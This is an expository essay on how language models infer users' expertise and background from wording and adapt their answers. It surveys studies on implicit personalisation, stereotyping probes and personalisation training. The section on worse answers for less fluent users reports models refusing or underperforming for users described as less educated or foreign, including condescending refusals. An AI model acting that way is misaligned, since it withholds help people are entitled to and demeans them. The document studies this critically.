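Suppose the statistician and the child both type "p-value definition". Experts leave out what seems obvious to them, and novices may not know what else to add, so a short message is poor evidence of expertise or inexperience. If 60% of experts and 50% of novices wrote messages this short, a short message would raise the probability that the user is an expert from 30% to only 34%. With identical wording and no history, a model following either company's rules has no basis for answering the two users differently.

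The rules can still produce an answer that works for both. Under the revised Model Spec, according to Mowshowitz, the model should cover the possible readings of an ambiguous request where it can. Here that takes only about 50 words, for a plain sentence followed by a formal one. It would take far more for "explain general relativity", where an answer for a child and an answer for a physicist have little in common. The model could also give the plain answer and offer more, but an offer that helps a terse novice gives everyone else an extra line to read. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a change in March to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", with "If you want…" as an example.

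A technical term is harder to interpret when the user is quoting it, because the model has to consider how the term is used as well as whether it appears. The nurse might type, "The report rejects the null hypothesis with p = 0.03. What does that mean?" A model that only looked for terms would put the chance that the user is an expert at 77%. But the nurse is quoting the term and asking what the sentence means. If 2% of experts and 10% of novices ask questions of that form, the chance is only about 8%.

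OpenAI's distinction between statements and inferences is useful because the nurse stated what the report contains but said nothing about understanding it. Anthropic's instruction to consider the goal behind a request is more useful for writing the answer, because the nurse presumably wants to know what the result means for patients. Answering with only a definition, at any technical level, would take the question too literally.

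Suppose a student asks "in one sentence, what's a p-value?" and several hours later asks how to interpret a confidence interval. If both questions come in the same conversation, the October 2025 text told the model to lean towards treating earlier context as still relevant, while taking into account how much time had passed. The time gap and the new topic suggest that the one-sentence limit no longer applies. The 2026 rule is clearer for a new conversation. KIberblick reports that the model shouldn't save a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one.

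This rule will sometimes be wrong about a person. Suppose 20% of people always prefer short answers and ask for one in half of their conversations, while everyone else asks in 5%. One request makes it 71% likely that the student is in the first group. Two more conversations without such a request lower that to 41%. But if the model had started shortening every answer after the first request, the student would have had no reason to ask again, whichever group they were in, so the lack of further requests would not help to identify their group.

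The rule is also safer, because the student only has to retype three words if the model wrongly discards them, but may get thin answers for months without knowing why if it wrongly keeps them.

### Inferring expertise from wording and typing

*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) tested how well a language model can infer what somebody knows from a single message. Forty people, mostly university students, used a chatbot to research tasks in chemistry, computer science and business. For each of 1,270 questions, participants rated their own expertise from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert), and the chatbot recorded how they typed. GPT-4.1 then predicted each rating from the question, a word-by-word summary of the typing (such as speed, pauses and deletions), and ten other questions from the same person with that person's ratings.

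GPT-4.1's predictions were off by an average of 0.49 levels when it had only the wording, 0.79 when it had only the typing, and 0.40 when it had both. The typing helped because people with more expertise typed technical terms faster and more evenly.

One self-rated expert in computer science asked the chatbot for everything it knew about two scheduling methods. From the wording alone, GPT-4.1 predicted a novice, on the grounds that people who want "everything" usually know little. When it also had data on how the person typed, it correctly predicted an expert. In another case, a self-rated beginner in chemistry fluently typed a question about spectroscopic properties and Raman activity. The typing alone suggested a proficient user, but the wording correctly indicated a beginner. Park and colleagues point out that this person used the technical terms only to ask for an explanation.

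Park and colleagues report that combining wording and typing reduced the error to 0.40 levels, 66% below the best earlier method's 1.16. But the earlier methods were a weak baseline. Slightly more than half the questions came from self-rated novices, so predicting "novice" every time would have been off by only about 0.95 and would have beaten all of them. An error of 0.40 is still far better than that constant guess, but it applies to somebody who has already rated their own knowledge ten times. The predictions became less accurate when those ten examples came from other people, as they would have to for a new user.

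In the main study, participants gave an average satisfaction rating of 4.36 out of 5 to answers written for their self-rated level and 3.71 to ordinary answers. Because those levels were self-reported rather than inferred, 16 of the participants later compared three answers to each of 522 questions they had asked. The table gives their average ratings.

| Self-rated level | Questions | No level given to the model | Self-rated level given | Inferred level given |
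|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 291 | 3.60 | 4.08 | 4.02 |
| Beginner | 72 | 3.49 | 4.15 | 3.96 |
| Intermediate | 90 | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| Proficient | 44 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 3.91 |
| Expert | 25 | 3.52 | 4.28 | 4.12 |

Overall, inferred levels did almost as well as self-ratings, scoring 3.98 against 4.01. People who rated themselves intermediate gained almost nothing when the model knew their level, while novices and experts gained a good deal. This would be expected if the default answer already suits intermediate readers. The evidence is limited because it comes from only 16 people, with 25 questions from experts, and concerns satisfaction rather than understanding.

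Self-ratings aren't tests of knowledge either. Some participants changed theirs during a session, raising them as a topic became familiar and lowering them when they met something unexpected. Park and colleagues also warn that typing varies with tiredness, the keyboard and motor impairments, so a slow typist could get an answer meant for beginners for reasons unrelated to how well they know the subject.

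### When the latest message counts for too much

In *ExPerT*, the current question was the main evidence. When a model also has a whole conversation to use, it can easily give the last message too much weight. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people who mix two languages. The language of an answer is a choice about form, like its depth, but a program can check it much more easily.

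The generated conversations featured imaginary Korean–English bilinguals whose command of their second language was limited, good enough for work, or native. Their level was evident only indirectly, for example from trouble with idioms or requests for simpler explanations. The final question mixed both languages, with one supplying most of the grammar. An answer passed if its main language was the user's first language or, for users with native command of both, the main language of the question.

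EXAONE, a 7.8-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, mostly answered in the main language of the question. It answered suitably 2% of the time when English speakers with limited Korean asked something mainly in Korean, and 19% of the time when Korean speakers with limited English asked something mainly in English. Across all users, it answered suitably 64% of the time, and a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family did so 65% of the time. A program that ignored the conversation and always copied the question's main language would answer suitably for four of the six kinds of user, or 67%.

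Telling the model about the user helps only partly. GPT-5.6 Terra, a larger OpenAI model, passed 63% of the time when it had to infer the user's background and apply a stated policy, and 78% when the prompt gave the background. So the model has difficulty both inferring the background and applying the policy.

Jang and colleagues then trained EXAONE on suitable answers, and afterwards used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing the right language. For users who weren't in the training data, the pass rate rose to 85%. But the trained model often gave the conversation too much weight. When people with native command of both languages asked something mainly in their second language, it answered in the language of the question only 39% of the time. Doubling the share of such people in the training data raised this to 47% and lowered results for the other users by less than two percentage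 points.

The rule for passing only approximates what people want. When 25 bilingual people chose suitable answers for the imaginary users, about 71% of their choices met the rule. The figure was 81% for users with limited skill in their second language, whom a wrong choice would harm most.

The same problem would arise with depth of explanation if a statistician asked a casual question after a long technical conversation. A model that followed only the latest message would explain what a sample is. If it relied only on the earlier conversation, it would use technical terms such as "supremum", even if the statistician had switched to plain language on purpose to get a sentence for a newspaper.

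### Whether models obey a stated length

Models can miss an explicit length target, even though it should be easier to follow than a cue. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the stated maximum in nearly half of the tests. *LIFEBench* (2025) gave 26 models targets of between 16 and 8,192 words. Most managed short targets reasonably well but deteriorated sharply beyond a certain length. Both tests predate the current leading models, and they suggest that short requests such as "in one sentence" were not the difficult ones even for older models.

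Ordinary preference training does little to teach a model to follow a length limit, since reward models can fail to recognise one, as Cai and colleagues found. Yuan and colleagues addressed this by adding a maximum length to the prompts in existing comparisons. If the answer that had originally won exceeded the limit, it now lost. The same pair of answers could therefore teach the model to write 250 words when the prompt didn't mention length and to stay under 100 when the prompt set that limit.

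Counting words can't show whether an answer followed the spirit of the request. A 70-word sentence with three subordinate clauses satisfies a request for an answer "in one sentence", and so does a formal definition given to a child who can't read it.

### When to ask instead of guessing

If the evidence leaves real doubt, the model can ask, "Do you want the formal definition or a plain explanation?" This costs the user some time and effort, say q on the scale where boring an expert costs 1. If the reply settles the matter, asking is worth it whenever q is smaller than the expected cost of the best guess:

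q < the smaller of P(expert) and c × P(novice)

When c is 3 and there is no cue, the best guess is the simple answer, which has an expected loss of 0.30. Once the technical term appears, the best guess is the deep answer, which has an expected loss of 3 × 35/155, or about 0.68. The cue makes it more likely that the user is an expert, but it also more than doubles the value of asking, because the risk is now giving a novice an answer they can't follow rather than boring an expert. If the user adds "I teach this", and the chance of an expert rises to 99%, the expected loss drops to 0.03 and a question would just be a nuisance.

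In a chat, correcting a wrong guess often takes the user no more effort than answering a question, because they can reply "simpler, please". Asking everyone first makes every user send a second message, even those for whom the guess would have been right. A question is more useful when a mistake would be hard to notice or would waste a lot of time. A nurse who misreads a trial report may not realise it, and a user might wait an hour for a 30-page report only to find it written at the wrong level.

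OpenAI's current rules follow roughly this logic. According to KIberblick, the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action is costly. In OpenAI's example, a model that pays bills automatically should stop and ask if the payee's bank details have changed. For matters of style, stating the assumption is often quicker than asking. "Assuming you know what a null hypothesis is" takes a second to read, and it immediately shows a novice that the answer was written for someone with more background.

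Standard preference data discourages clarifying questions, because raters compare single replies and a question contains no answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi, in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), instead simulate the next stage of the conversation. If a candidate reply is a question, simulated users with different meanings in mind respond to it, and the model then answers each of them. The question is preferred if those answers are better than what a direct reply would have given the same users.

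Models trained this way scored 5% higher than conventionally trained ones on giving each user the answer that fitted their meaning. A version that also learned when not to ask was 3% more accurate at deciding whether a clarifying question was necessary. These tests used ambiguous factual questions, where a simulated user only has to know which meaning they intended. To train questions about depth in the same way, a developer would need a simulated novice who doesn't understand the formal definition, and a language model trained on many statistics textbooks is unlikely to simulate one well.

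## What wording reveals about who the user is

The words people use to say what they want often also show who they are. Suppose the nurse types, "Please explain me what means p-value in this trial, easy words." The last two words are an instruction about how simple the explanation should be, and the grammar suggests that English isn't the nurse's first language. A model could respond to the grammar by choosing common words and short sentences. It could also associate imperfect English with people who wouldn't follow a warning about misreading p-values, and drop the warning even though the nurse didn't ask for less information.

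Many other cues suggest something about the user in addition to their literal meaning. The spelling "colour" suggests a British writer, slang suggests an age group, and dialect suggests a region or race. A question about cheap flights suggests an income level, and a remark about gun control suggests a political party. Implicit personalisation occurs when a model infers a user's background from such cues and changes its answer as a result.

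### From cue to background to answer

Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, explain the idea with a question about sport. Someone who asks "What color is a football?" probably writes American English, so the helpful answer is brown. Someone who writes "colour" probably means the ball used in soccer, which is traditionally black and white. In their causal diagram, a message affects the answer along two paths:

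- wording → meaning of the question → answer
- wording → inferred background → answer

Implicit personalisation is the path through the background. Formally, it exists if there are two backgrounds, b₀ and b₁, for which

P(answer | do) ≠ P(answer | do)

The "do" means that an experimenter sets the background directly without changing the meaning of the question. Comparing the answers British and American users get wouldn't be enough, because the two groups may ask different things.

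Researchers can't carry out this experiment exactly because they don't know where in the network a model stores the background, or whether it stores one at all. Jin and colleagues instead rewrite a question in another style while preserving its meaning, then collect the model's answers to both versions. They repeat this for many questions and count a consistent difference between the paired answers as evidence of implicit personalisation.

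Rewriting a prompt to suggest a different background also changes its wording, so the answer could change without the model inferring anything about the user. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) found what looks like an example in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They gave three models 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice, and signalled the user's race or gender through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a plain statement. They also asked the models to guess the user's race. OLMo 2, an open model, never guessed that someone writing African American English was Black, but its advice to these users differed by 4 to 8% from its advice on the same questions in standard English. This was the largest dialect gap of the three models. Either the dialect affected the advice without the model inferring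 race, or the model's stated guesses don't reflect what it infers.

Jin and colleagues applied their method to seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. All seven answered differently when American words and spellings replaced British ones. Most were also less accurate when a user had first expressed a false belief about something else, such as saying that the earth is flat before asking whether vaccines cause autism. GPT-4's accuracy was 89% for users who had stated a true belief and 7 points lower for those who had stated a false one.

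The paper's test of essay writing is harder to interpret. GPT-4 rewrote 518 essay prompts in African American English and in an imitation of a learner's English, with errors such as "Peopls are never satisfy". The paper reports a gap in essay quality only for Alpaca, an early open model. But five of the other six models also show a gap by the paper's own threshold for significance, and the direction varies between models.

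### Reading the background inside a model

A linear probe gives researchers a more direct look at the inferred background. As a model reads a conversation, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. There are 5,120 of them in the Llama 2 chat model that *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* examines. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

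P(the user belongs to the group) = σ(w · x)

Here x is the list of numbers, w is the list of weights, and σ is the same logistic function that reward models use. Researchers train the probe's weights on conversations where they already know the user's group. Because the probe is so simple, it can succeed only if the numbers already encode the user's group in a simple form.

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use this information in its answers. To test whether it does, the researchers added a multiple of a probe's weights to the model's internal numbers, which pushed the model towards treating the user as a member of the group that the probe detects. When they asked about transport to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they pushed it towards treating the user as having low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

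TalkTuner is a dashboard that sits beside the chat and shows the model's current estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a level of confidence for each. Users can correct an attribute and get a new answer. Nineteen people tried it while planning a trip, an outfit and an exercise routine. One man asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, set his socioeconomic status to low, and got an eight-day one. Three participants received more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Five participants were uncomfortable seeing what the model had inferred, though participants generally wanted to see it and be able to correct it.

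After six turns, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. A display that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants had degrees, at least 17 were adults under 35, and 11 were women. Over all turns, the dashboard was less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%).

### Stereotyped tastes

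The dashboard's probes were trained on conversations in which language models played members of each group, often by drawing on stereotypes. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, separated what users say about themselves from the stereotypes that their tastes evoke. They built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them on three small open models. In each conversation, a simulated user either stated their age group, gender, race or socioeconomic status or gave no such information. The user then asked for advice over six rounds, mentioning foods, drinks, hobbies or traits. Some were neutral, such as bread, and others were stereotypical of a group, such as miso soup.

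When users said nothing about their race, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 classified them as Asian in 7.4% of conversations where they mentioned neutral tastes and 98.8% of those where they mentioned stereotypically Asian ones. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 0% and 24.6%. Stating an identity helped the probes classify users correctly, but not always. When white users mentioned tastes associated with another group, Gemma's probe favoured that group over the one they had stated.

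Asking the models directly rarely revealed these assumptions. They almost never named the stereotyped group in reply to "What is my race?" But when a user with stereotypically Asian tastes asked for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

The probe results need some caution. Even in neutral conversations, the probes for Gemma and Llama drifted towards classifying users as children, for no obvious reason. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* found that probes trained on outright statements can also fail in natural conversation. The figure of 98.8% shows that stereotyped tastes moved Gemma's internal state closer to the state that "I am Asian" produces, but not that Gemma would treat the two users alike.

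### Suppressing the signal

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of cues without training a probe. For each of 50 scenarios, GPT-4o wrote a five-turn conversation with one cue per turn, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration, and a matching conversation with neutral details. Both ended with the same request for five films. The researchers compared the plots of the recommended films, and they also compared the models' internal activity as it finished reading the request:

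signal = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

A is the list of numbers at a given layer, and the double bars denote its overall size. The signal was averaged over the layers that carried the cue's effect on the answer.

The correlation between the signal and the change in recommended films was highest, at 0.87, for Llama 3 with cues associated with Asian users. It was much weaker where the films hardly changed. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models tested, while cues associated with white users had no significant effect on any model.

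To find out whether the signal affects the films or merely accompanies the change, Yan and colleagues suppressed it in three of the models as they wrote their answers. If h is the model's internal activity and v is the direction associated with race, the altered activity is

h − α (v · h) v

Setting α to 1 removes the part of the activity that lies along v. In one model, Qwen3-8B, setting α to 5 lowered the share of films with racial associations by about 13 percentage points in conversations with cues about both race and age. Suppressing a random direction had almost no effect.

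That is good evidence of cause, but the technique is imprecise. At α = 5, the part of the activity along v becomes minus four times its original size, which pushes the model strongly in the opposite direction. In the same conversations, films associated with an age group also became about 10 points less common, although the target was race. Yan and colleagues note that their cues also introduce topics. A model may recommend a film about Black families because Kwanzaa came up, without representing the user as Black.

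### From four opinions to a party

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, extends a user's opinions to subjects the user hasn't mentioned. They created a Republican-leaning and a Democratic-leaning persona, each with views on gun rights, abortion, vaccination, and diversity programmes. ChatGPT received these views either through custom instructions, which users write to apply to every chat, or through its memory of earlier chats. They then asked eight questions in new chats and compared the answers with those from an account with no stated views.

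When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT included securing the border in its answer for the Republican-leaning persona with custom instructions, and electoral reform and clean energy in its answer for the Democratic-leaning persona. Neither persona had mentioned these subjects, so ChatGPT seems to have inferred a party's programme from four opinions. Its answers to a request for recent scientific developments barely differed.

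On average, answers for the account with no political views shared about 32% of their distinct words with those for the Democratic-leaning persona, and 25 to 26% with those for the Republican-leaning one. The default answers may fit Democratic voters better. However, the study is small and most answers came from a single attempt, so some of the differences may be chance. The researchers would need repeated answers from the same account to know how much overlap to expect.

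### How large the differences are in real conversations

Planted cues are stronger than most of the cues in what people write. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, instead used real conversations from the PRISM dataset. They followed each conversation with questions about medical care, legal rights, government benefits, politics and salaries. The correct answers didn't depend on the user's identity, but in some of these areas Llama 3 and Qwen3 answered more than half of the questions differently for Black and white users, or for women and men.

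That figure includes every statistically significant difference, however small. Kearney and colleagues measured the probability of "yes" and "no", so a difference could count even if every user got the same answer. They also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence has the most effect.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the answers themselves changed. It tested three other open models, the newest being Qwen3.6, on 50 questions from each area. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest averaged $360 and was at most $571. In the other areas, the largest gap was just under 5 percentage points, or about 2.5 of the 50 questions. Individual conversations mattered far more and could change the recommended salary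 by up to $20,000.

The topic of the earlier conversation explained much of this variation. One model recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or job hunting. Younger users discussed job hunting more often, so they could get slightly lower recommendations even if the model had inferred nothing about their age. The models seemed to infer little about users. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, guessed seven attributes of the PRISM users with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Only its guesses of gender and English proficiency were more accurate than always choosing the most common group.

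The type of cue also matters. Tonneau and colleagues found that models responded very similarly to Black and white users when the same kind of cue conveyed race, with a correlation of about 0.98. When different kinds of cue conveyed the same race, the correlation was only about 0.66. In eight of nine combinations of model and subject, one cue suggested that Black users got more favourable answers and another suggested the opposite. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also compares several kinds of cue, and describes conversation histories as the most realistic because they are present in every chat after the first message.

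In realistic conversations, yes-or-no advice and answers about salaries differ much less between groups than the early reports suggested. However, these tests are of little use for studying response style, because a one-word answer can't vary in depth.

### Worse answers for less fluent users

A model could also give some groups worse answers. The best-known evidence comes from the models of 2024. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) placed a short biography of the user before 1,817 multiple-choice questions, some from science exams and some designed to expose common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B all did significantly worse on the misconception questions when the biography described someone with little education or limited English. GPT-4 did not do significantly worse on the science questions.

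Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the time when a biography described the user as foreign and having little education, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In one refusal, Claude said the question "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking.

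These results are mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and people rarely introduce themselves with a biography before asking an exam question. The researchers acknowledge that their biographies may have exaggerated the effect by caricaturing the groups. Some of Claude's replies were in broken English, which suggests it was sometimes imitating the person described rather than answering them.

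In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) came closer to ordinary use by varying the fluency of the request itself. They started with real requests for writing help that people had typed in Chinese. A language model translated each one into English several times, with aspects such as organisation and vocabulary set at one of four levels of proficiency. Thirty-four open models answered 5,000 of the resulting prompts. Another model scored each answer against a clean version of the request, so it could judge the answer by what the user had meant.

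Less fluent requests got worse answers. Improving one aspect of fluency by one level raised answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, while making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21. The scores had a correlation of 0.55 with human ratings, so they are only a moderate guide to quality.

This gap may come from unclear requests rather than from an inference about the user. Two of the aspects that mattered most were how well the request developed its ideas and its spelling and punctuation, which Zhou and colleagues suggest affect how clearly it comes across. In Jin and colleagues' diagram, the loss may occur on the path through the meaning of the question. If so, the remedy would be a model that understands imperfect English better, and hiding the user's background from it wouldn't help.

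The models didn't copy misspellings into their answers, but they did mirror weak organisation and limited vocabulary. Plain vocabulary may be welcome when the nurse wants an explanation, but it is a disadvantage in a job application, because an employer will read the application and the nurse may have asked for help in order to sound more fluent.

### Adaptation and stereotyping

Jin and colleagues classify adapting to a user's culture as good for the user, and writing lower-quality essays for some groups as bad. But half of their questions about culture ask for opinions, such as whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. The same cue can support both a good inference and a bad one. British spelling is decent evidence of which sport somebody means by "football", but it is no reason to give them a different moral opinion.

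| Cue | Adaptation | Stereotyping |
|---|---|---|
| Errors typical of a learner of English | Common words and short sentences, with the warning about p-values kept | No warning, or a refusal because the subject seems too technical |
| "Colour" in a question about football | A description of a black-and-white ball | A different verdict on drinking alcohol |
| A small budget for a trip to Hawaii | The cheapest connecting flights first | A claim that no direct flights exist |
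| A man's interest in clothing design | Outfit ideas that draw on the interest | A suggestion that he wear a dress |

One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the reason for the change still holds without mentioning a group. "Use common words, because the message contains errors that fluent writers rarely make" doesn't depend on the nurse's nationality, and plain words do little harm if the nurse was fluent but typing in a hurry. "Suggest a dress, because people who like clothing design are usually women" depends entirely on the group, so it fails for a man who likes clothing design.

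The check has exceptions, because belonging to a group is sometimes itself a good reason to change the response. For example, a child should get films suitable for children, and Yan and colleagues warn that suppressing the signal for age could remove this protection along with the stereotypes.

A model that adapts its wording to the user also has to preserve the answer's meaning. Calling a p-value "the chance that the result was luck" would use words a learner knows, but it would teach them a common misunderstanding.

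When a model adapts its answer to a user's wording, omissions are harder to judge than simpler vocabulary. Suppose a nurse who is less fluent in English gets two correct sentences, while a fluent colleague gets the same two plus a warning. Neither answer contains an error, and the nurse might even have wanted the shorter one. But the nurse can't ask for a warning without knowing it exists, so a model should need stronger evidence to omit it than to replace a difficult word.

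### What ignoring the cues would cost

A developer could try to solve these problems by making models ignore all cues about a user's background. This would also cause harm, because the answers would still suit the typical user. The learner of English would get the default vocabulary, and the child would get films chosen for an adult. Both could ask for something else, but the learner would have to ask in a language they find difficult.

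Some evidence suggests that the default answer already suits some groups better than others. In the tests by Tonneau and colleagues, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 guessed that nearly every user who gave no cue was white, although GPT-5.2 usually answered that it didn't know. In the film experiment, cues associated with white users did not significantly change the recommendations. This would be expected if the default recommendations were already the ones a white user would get, but those cues may also have been weaker.

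Making a model ignore cues is also difficult. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* reports that an instruction not to base advice on the user's characteristics worked only for political questions. In the film experiment, a similar instruction sometimes moved recommendations further towards the stereotype. *Reading Between the Prompts* reports that after an attempt to steer models' internal activity towards "no information" about the user, the models generally mentioned the stereotyped group more often in their advice and stories.

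The objection is much stronger for cues about what a person needs than for guesses about their group, because people within a group differ so much. Suppose learners of English and native speakers are equally common, and 60% of learners but only 45% of native speakers prefer plain words. Giving everyone plain words satisfies 52.5% of people. Giving each group what its majority prefers satisfies 57.5% if the model always identifies the group correctly, and 54.5% if it is right 80% of the time. If a majority of both groups preferred plain words, knowing the group wouldn't change the model's choice.

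A request for easy words is better evidence, because it comes from the person who will read the answer. A dashboard can make such requests easier, and one participant in the TalkTuner study liked clicking a button instead of typing a long description of themselves. Another pointed out that someone with little money might not enjoy selecting "low" socioeconomic status. A button for plain words would spare the nurse that discomfort, because the nurse could change the answer without saying who they are.

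## What fitting answers to one person requires

A button for plain words changes only one answer. For the nurse to get plain words tomorrow without pressing it again, a chat system needs some evidence of the nurse's preferences, a stored representation of them, and a way to use that representation when answering. It also needs a rule for when a new request should override the stored preference, because the same nurse may one day want the formal definition.

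### Evidence about one person

Kirk and colleagues distinguish active personalisation, which uses preferences that people state or show by judging answers, from passive personalisation, which infers them from chat history, demographics or psychological profiles. A switch for shorter replies is active and takes one click. Custom instructions are also active and can include far more detail, such as "I teach statistics, so skip the basics". Memory of earlier chats is largely passive. It takes no effort from the user, but inferences from those chats can be wrong without the user noticing.

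Stated preferences usually leave out trade-offs. A statistician who asks for short, expert answers hasn't said which matters more when an answer can't be both. Having the statistician choose between a long expert answer and a short introductory one would settle that, but the statistician would have to read two answers instead of one, and the developer would have to record who chose what.

Some methods need several people to judge the same pair of answers, as well as a record of who chose which. One is the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), which learns from data the main ways people's tastes differ. If everyone judges different pairs, a difference between verdicts could come from either the people or the answers. The participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so they had no pairs in common. Shenfeld and colleagues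 therefore added judgements from language models playing users, which brought the data to 50 judgements per prompt.

People send follow-up messages such as "simpler, please" in ordinary use, so collecting them takes little extra effort, but many people never send one. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) started with about 20,000 logged ChatGPT conversations from a collection meant to be rich in feedback. Around 6,000 of them ended after the first answer. Those users may have been satisfied or may have given up.

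Sometimes a developer has only the person's own writing. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, point out that most datasets for personalised writing have a single text per prompt, so developers must build the comparison pairs, and badly chosen pairs can make the result fit the user less well. Writing is also weak evidence of what someone likes to read. The nurse may send colleagues two-word messages and still want a full explanation of a trial report.

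### A profile in words

According to Kirk and colleagues, deployed systems typically personalise answers by adding information about the user to the system prompt, the hidden text that comes before a conversation. Such systems add both custom instructions and memories to the text the model reads, and use the same model weights for everyone. If the nurse deletes "prefers plain words", the model returns to its default answers in the next conversation, unless the product has stored the same information elsewhere.

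A written description of a user is easy to inspect and correct, but the model has to process it again for every answer. Kirk and colleagues gave some models only a user's demographics and others a longer profile, which GPT-4o wrote from the user's demographics, stated preferences and rated conversations. Overall, these prompts used 38 times as many tokens as the method that stored users' tastes as numbers.

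Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, train a model to write shorter and more useful profiles. One language model, the profile writer, reads the evidence about a person and produces eight candidate profiles. A second model then uses each candidate to predict which of two answers the person preferred. Training rewards the writer for candidates that keep this loss low:

−log σ( β log[ π(A | x, z) / π₀(A | x) ] − β log[ π(B | x, z) / π₀(B | x) ] )

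This is the DPO loss with the written profile z added. In the first stage of training, the second model stays fixed, so the loss can fall only if the profiles improve. A profile lowers the loss only if it adds information about the person's preference that the prompt doesn't supply. The profile "likes technical answers" may add little for someone whose questions are always full of technical terms.

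Chen and colleagues tested the method on explanations of scientific topics for simulated readers at five educational levels. The evidence for each reader was four comparisons, which together averaged 3,175 tokens. The writer's summaries averaged 536 tokens before training, and its profiles averaged 53 afterwards, although the training did not penalise length. A profile for a child included "child-centric language and simple definitions", and one for an expert included "technical accuracy and technical jargon".

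When a small Llama model answered with these profiles, GPT-4o judged the answers a better fit than the default 64% of the time. The rate was 49% with the raw comparisons in the prompt and 47% with the untrained summaries. Instructing the untrained writer to be brief shortened its summaries to 79 tokens but left the rate at 48%, so the gain came from the profiles' content.

The profiles also worked with eight other models not used in the training. The average rate was 71% with the profiles and 63% with the raw comparisons. But DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, two of the stronger models, did at least as well with the raw comparisons. For models that can find the pattern in a person's history themselves, the main benefit of a trained profile may be a shorter prompt.

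Other models may not be able to use a profile, even if it is written in words. In a further test with a smaller model, Chen and colleagues alternated between training the profile writer and training the model that read its profiles. The profiles grew to about 2,000 tokens. When a model without this training used them, GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers to the default ones only 17% of the time.

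### A profile in numbers

People can't always describe their tastes, and some methods learn them from choices without putting them into words. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) represent each person by an embedding, a set of numbers that training adjusts. Kirk and colleagues used this method, called P-DPO, to train on individuals' own ratings.

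A language model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. P-DPO places ten extra lists in front of the prompt, as if the user had begun with ten words that exist in no dictionary. Training adjusts these lists, along with the model's ordinary weights, to minimise

−α log σ( β log[ π(A | x, u) / π₀(A | x) ] − β log[ π(B | x, u) / π₀(B | x) ] )
− (1 − α) log σ( β log[ π(A | x, u₀) / π₀(A | x) ] − β log[ π(B | x, u₀) / π₀(B | x) ] )

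The first line is the DPO loss for a comparison made by user u. The model π now receives the user's embedding as well as the prompt x, so training can make long answers more likely for one person and short ones for another. The starting model π₀ receives no embedding.

The second line uses the same comparison but replaces u with a generic user, u₀. Every comparison in the dataset contributes to this line, so u₀ comes to represent the pooled preferences of all users. The number α, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between the two lines. Li and colleagues set it to 0.5 in their main tests. At α = 0, only the second line counts, and training amounts to ordinary DPO with a shared prefix.

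P-DPO gives newcomers the embedding of a generic user. In most chat models, the typical user is a by-product of training, but in P-DPO it has its own entry in the table of users. This makes it easier to examine than a typical user spread through the weights, and a developer could choose which comparisons train it. The generic embedding can still favour the majority. Li and colleagues simulated ten raters of summaries, seven of whom always preferred the longer one and three the shorter one. With the generic embedding, the model wrote long summaries, about as long as those from ordinary DPO, so a newcomer who likes short summaries would get long ones. If newcomers have written a description of themselves, the model can use that as well.

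The model wrote empty summaries for the three raters who preferred shorter ones. Li and colleagues count this as the correct result. If a rater always picks the shorter text, the Bradley–Terry model assigns more reward the shorter a text is, so an empty summary scores highest. The simulation shows that the method learned the raters' rule, but no real reader who prefers 30 words to 50 wants zero. To learn how short is too short, a method needs some comparisons in which the shorter answer loses for that reason.

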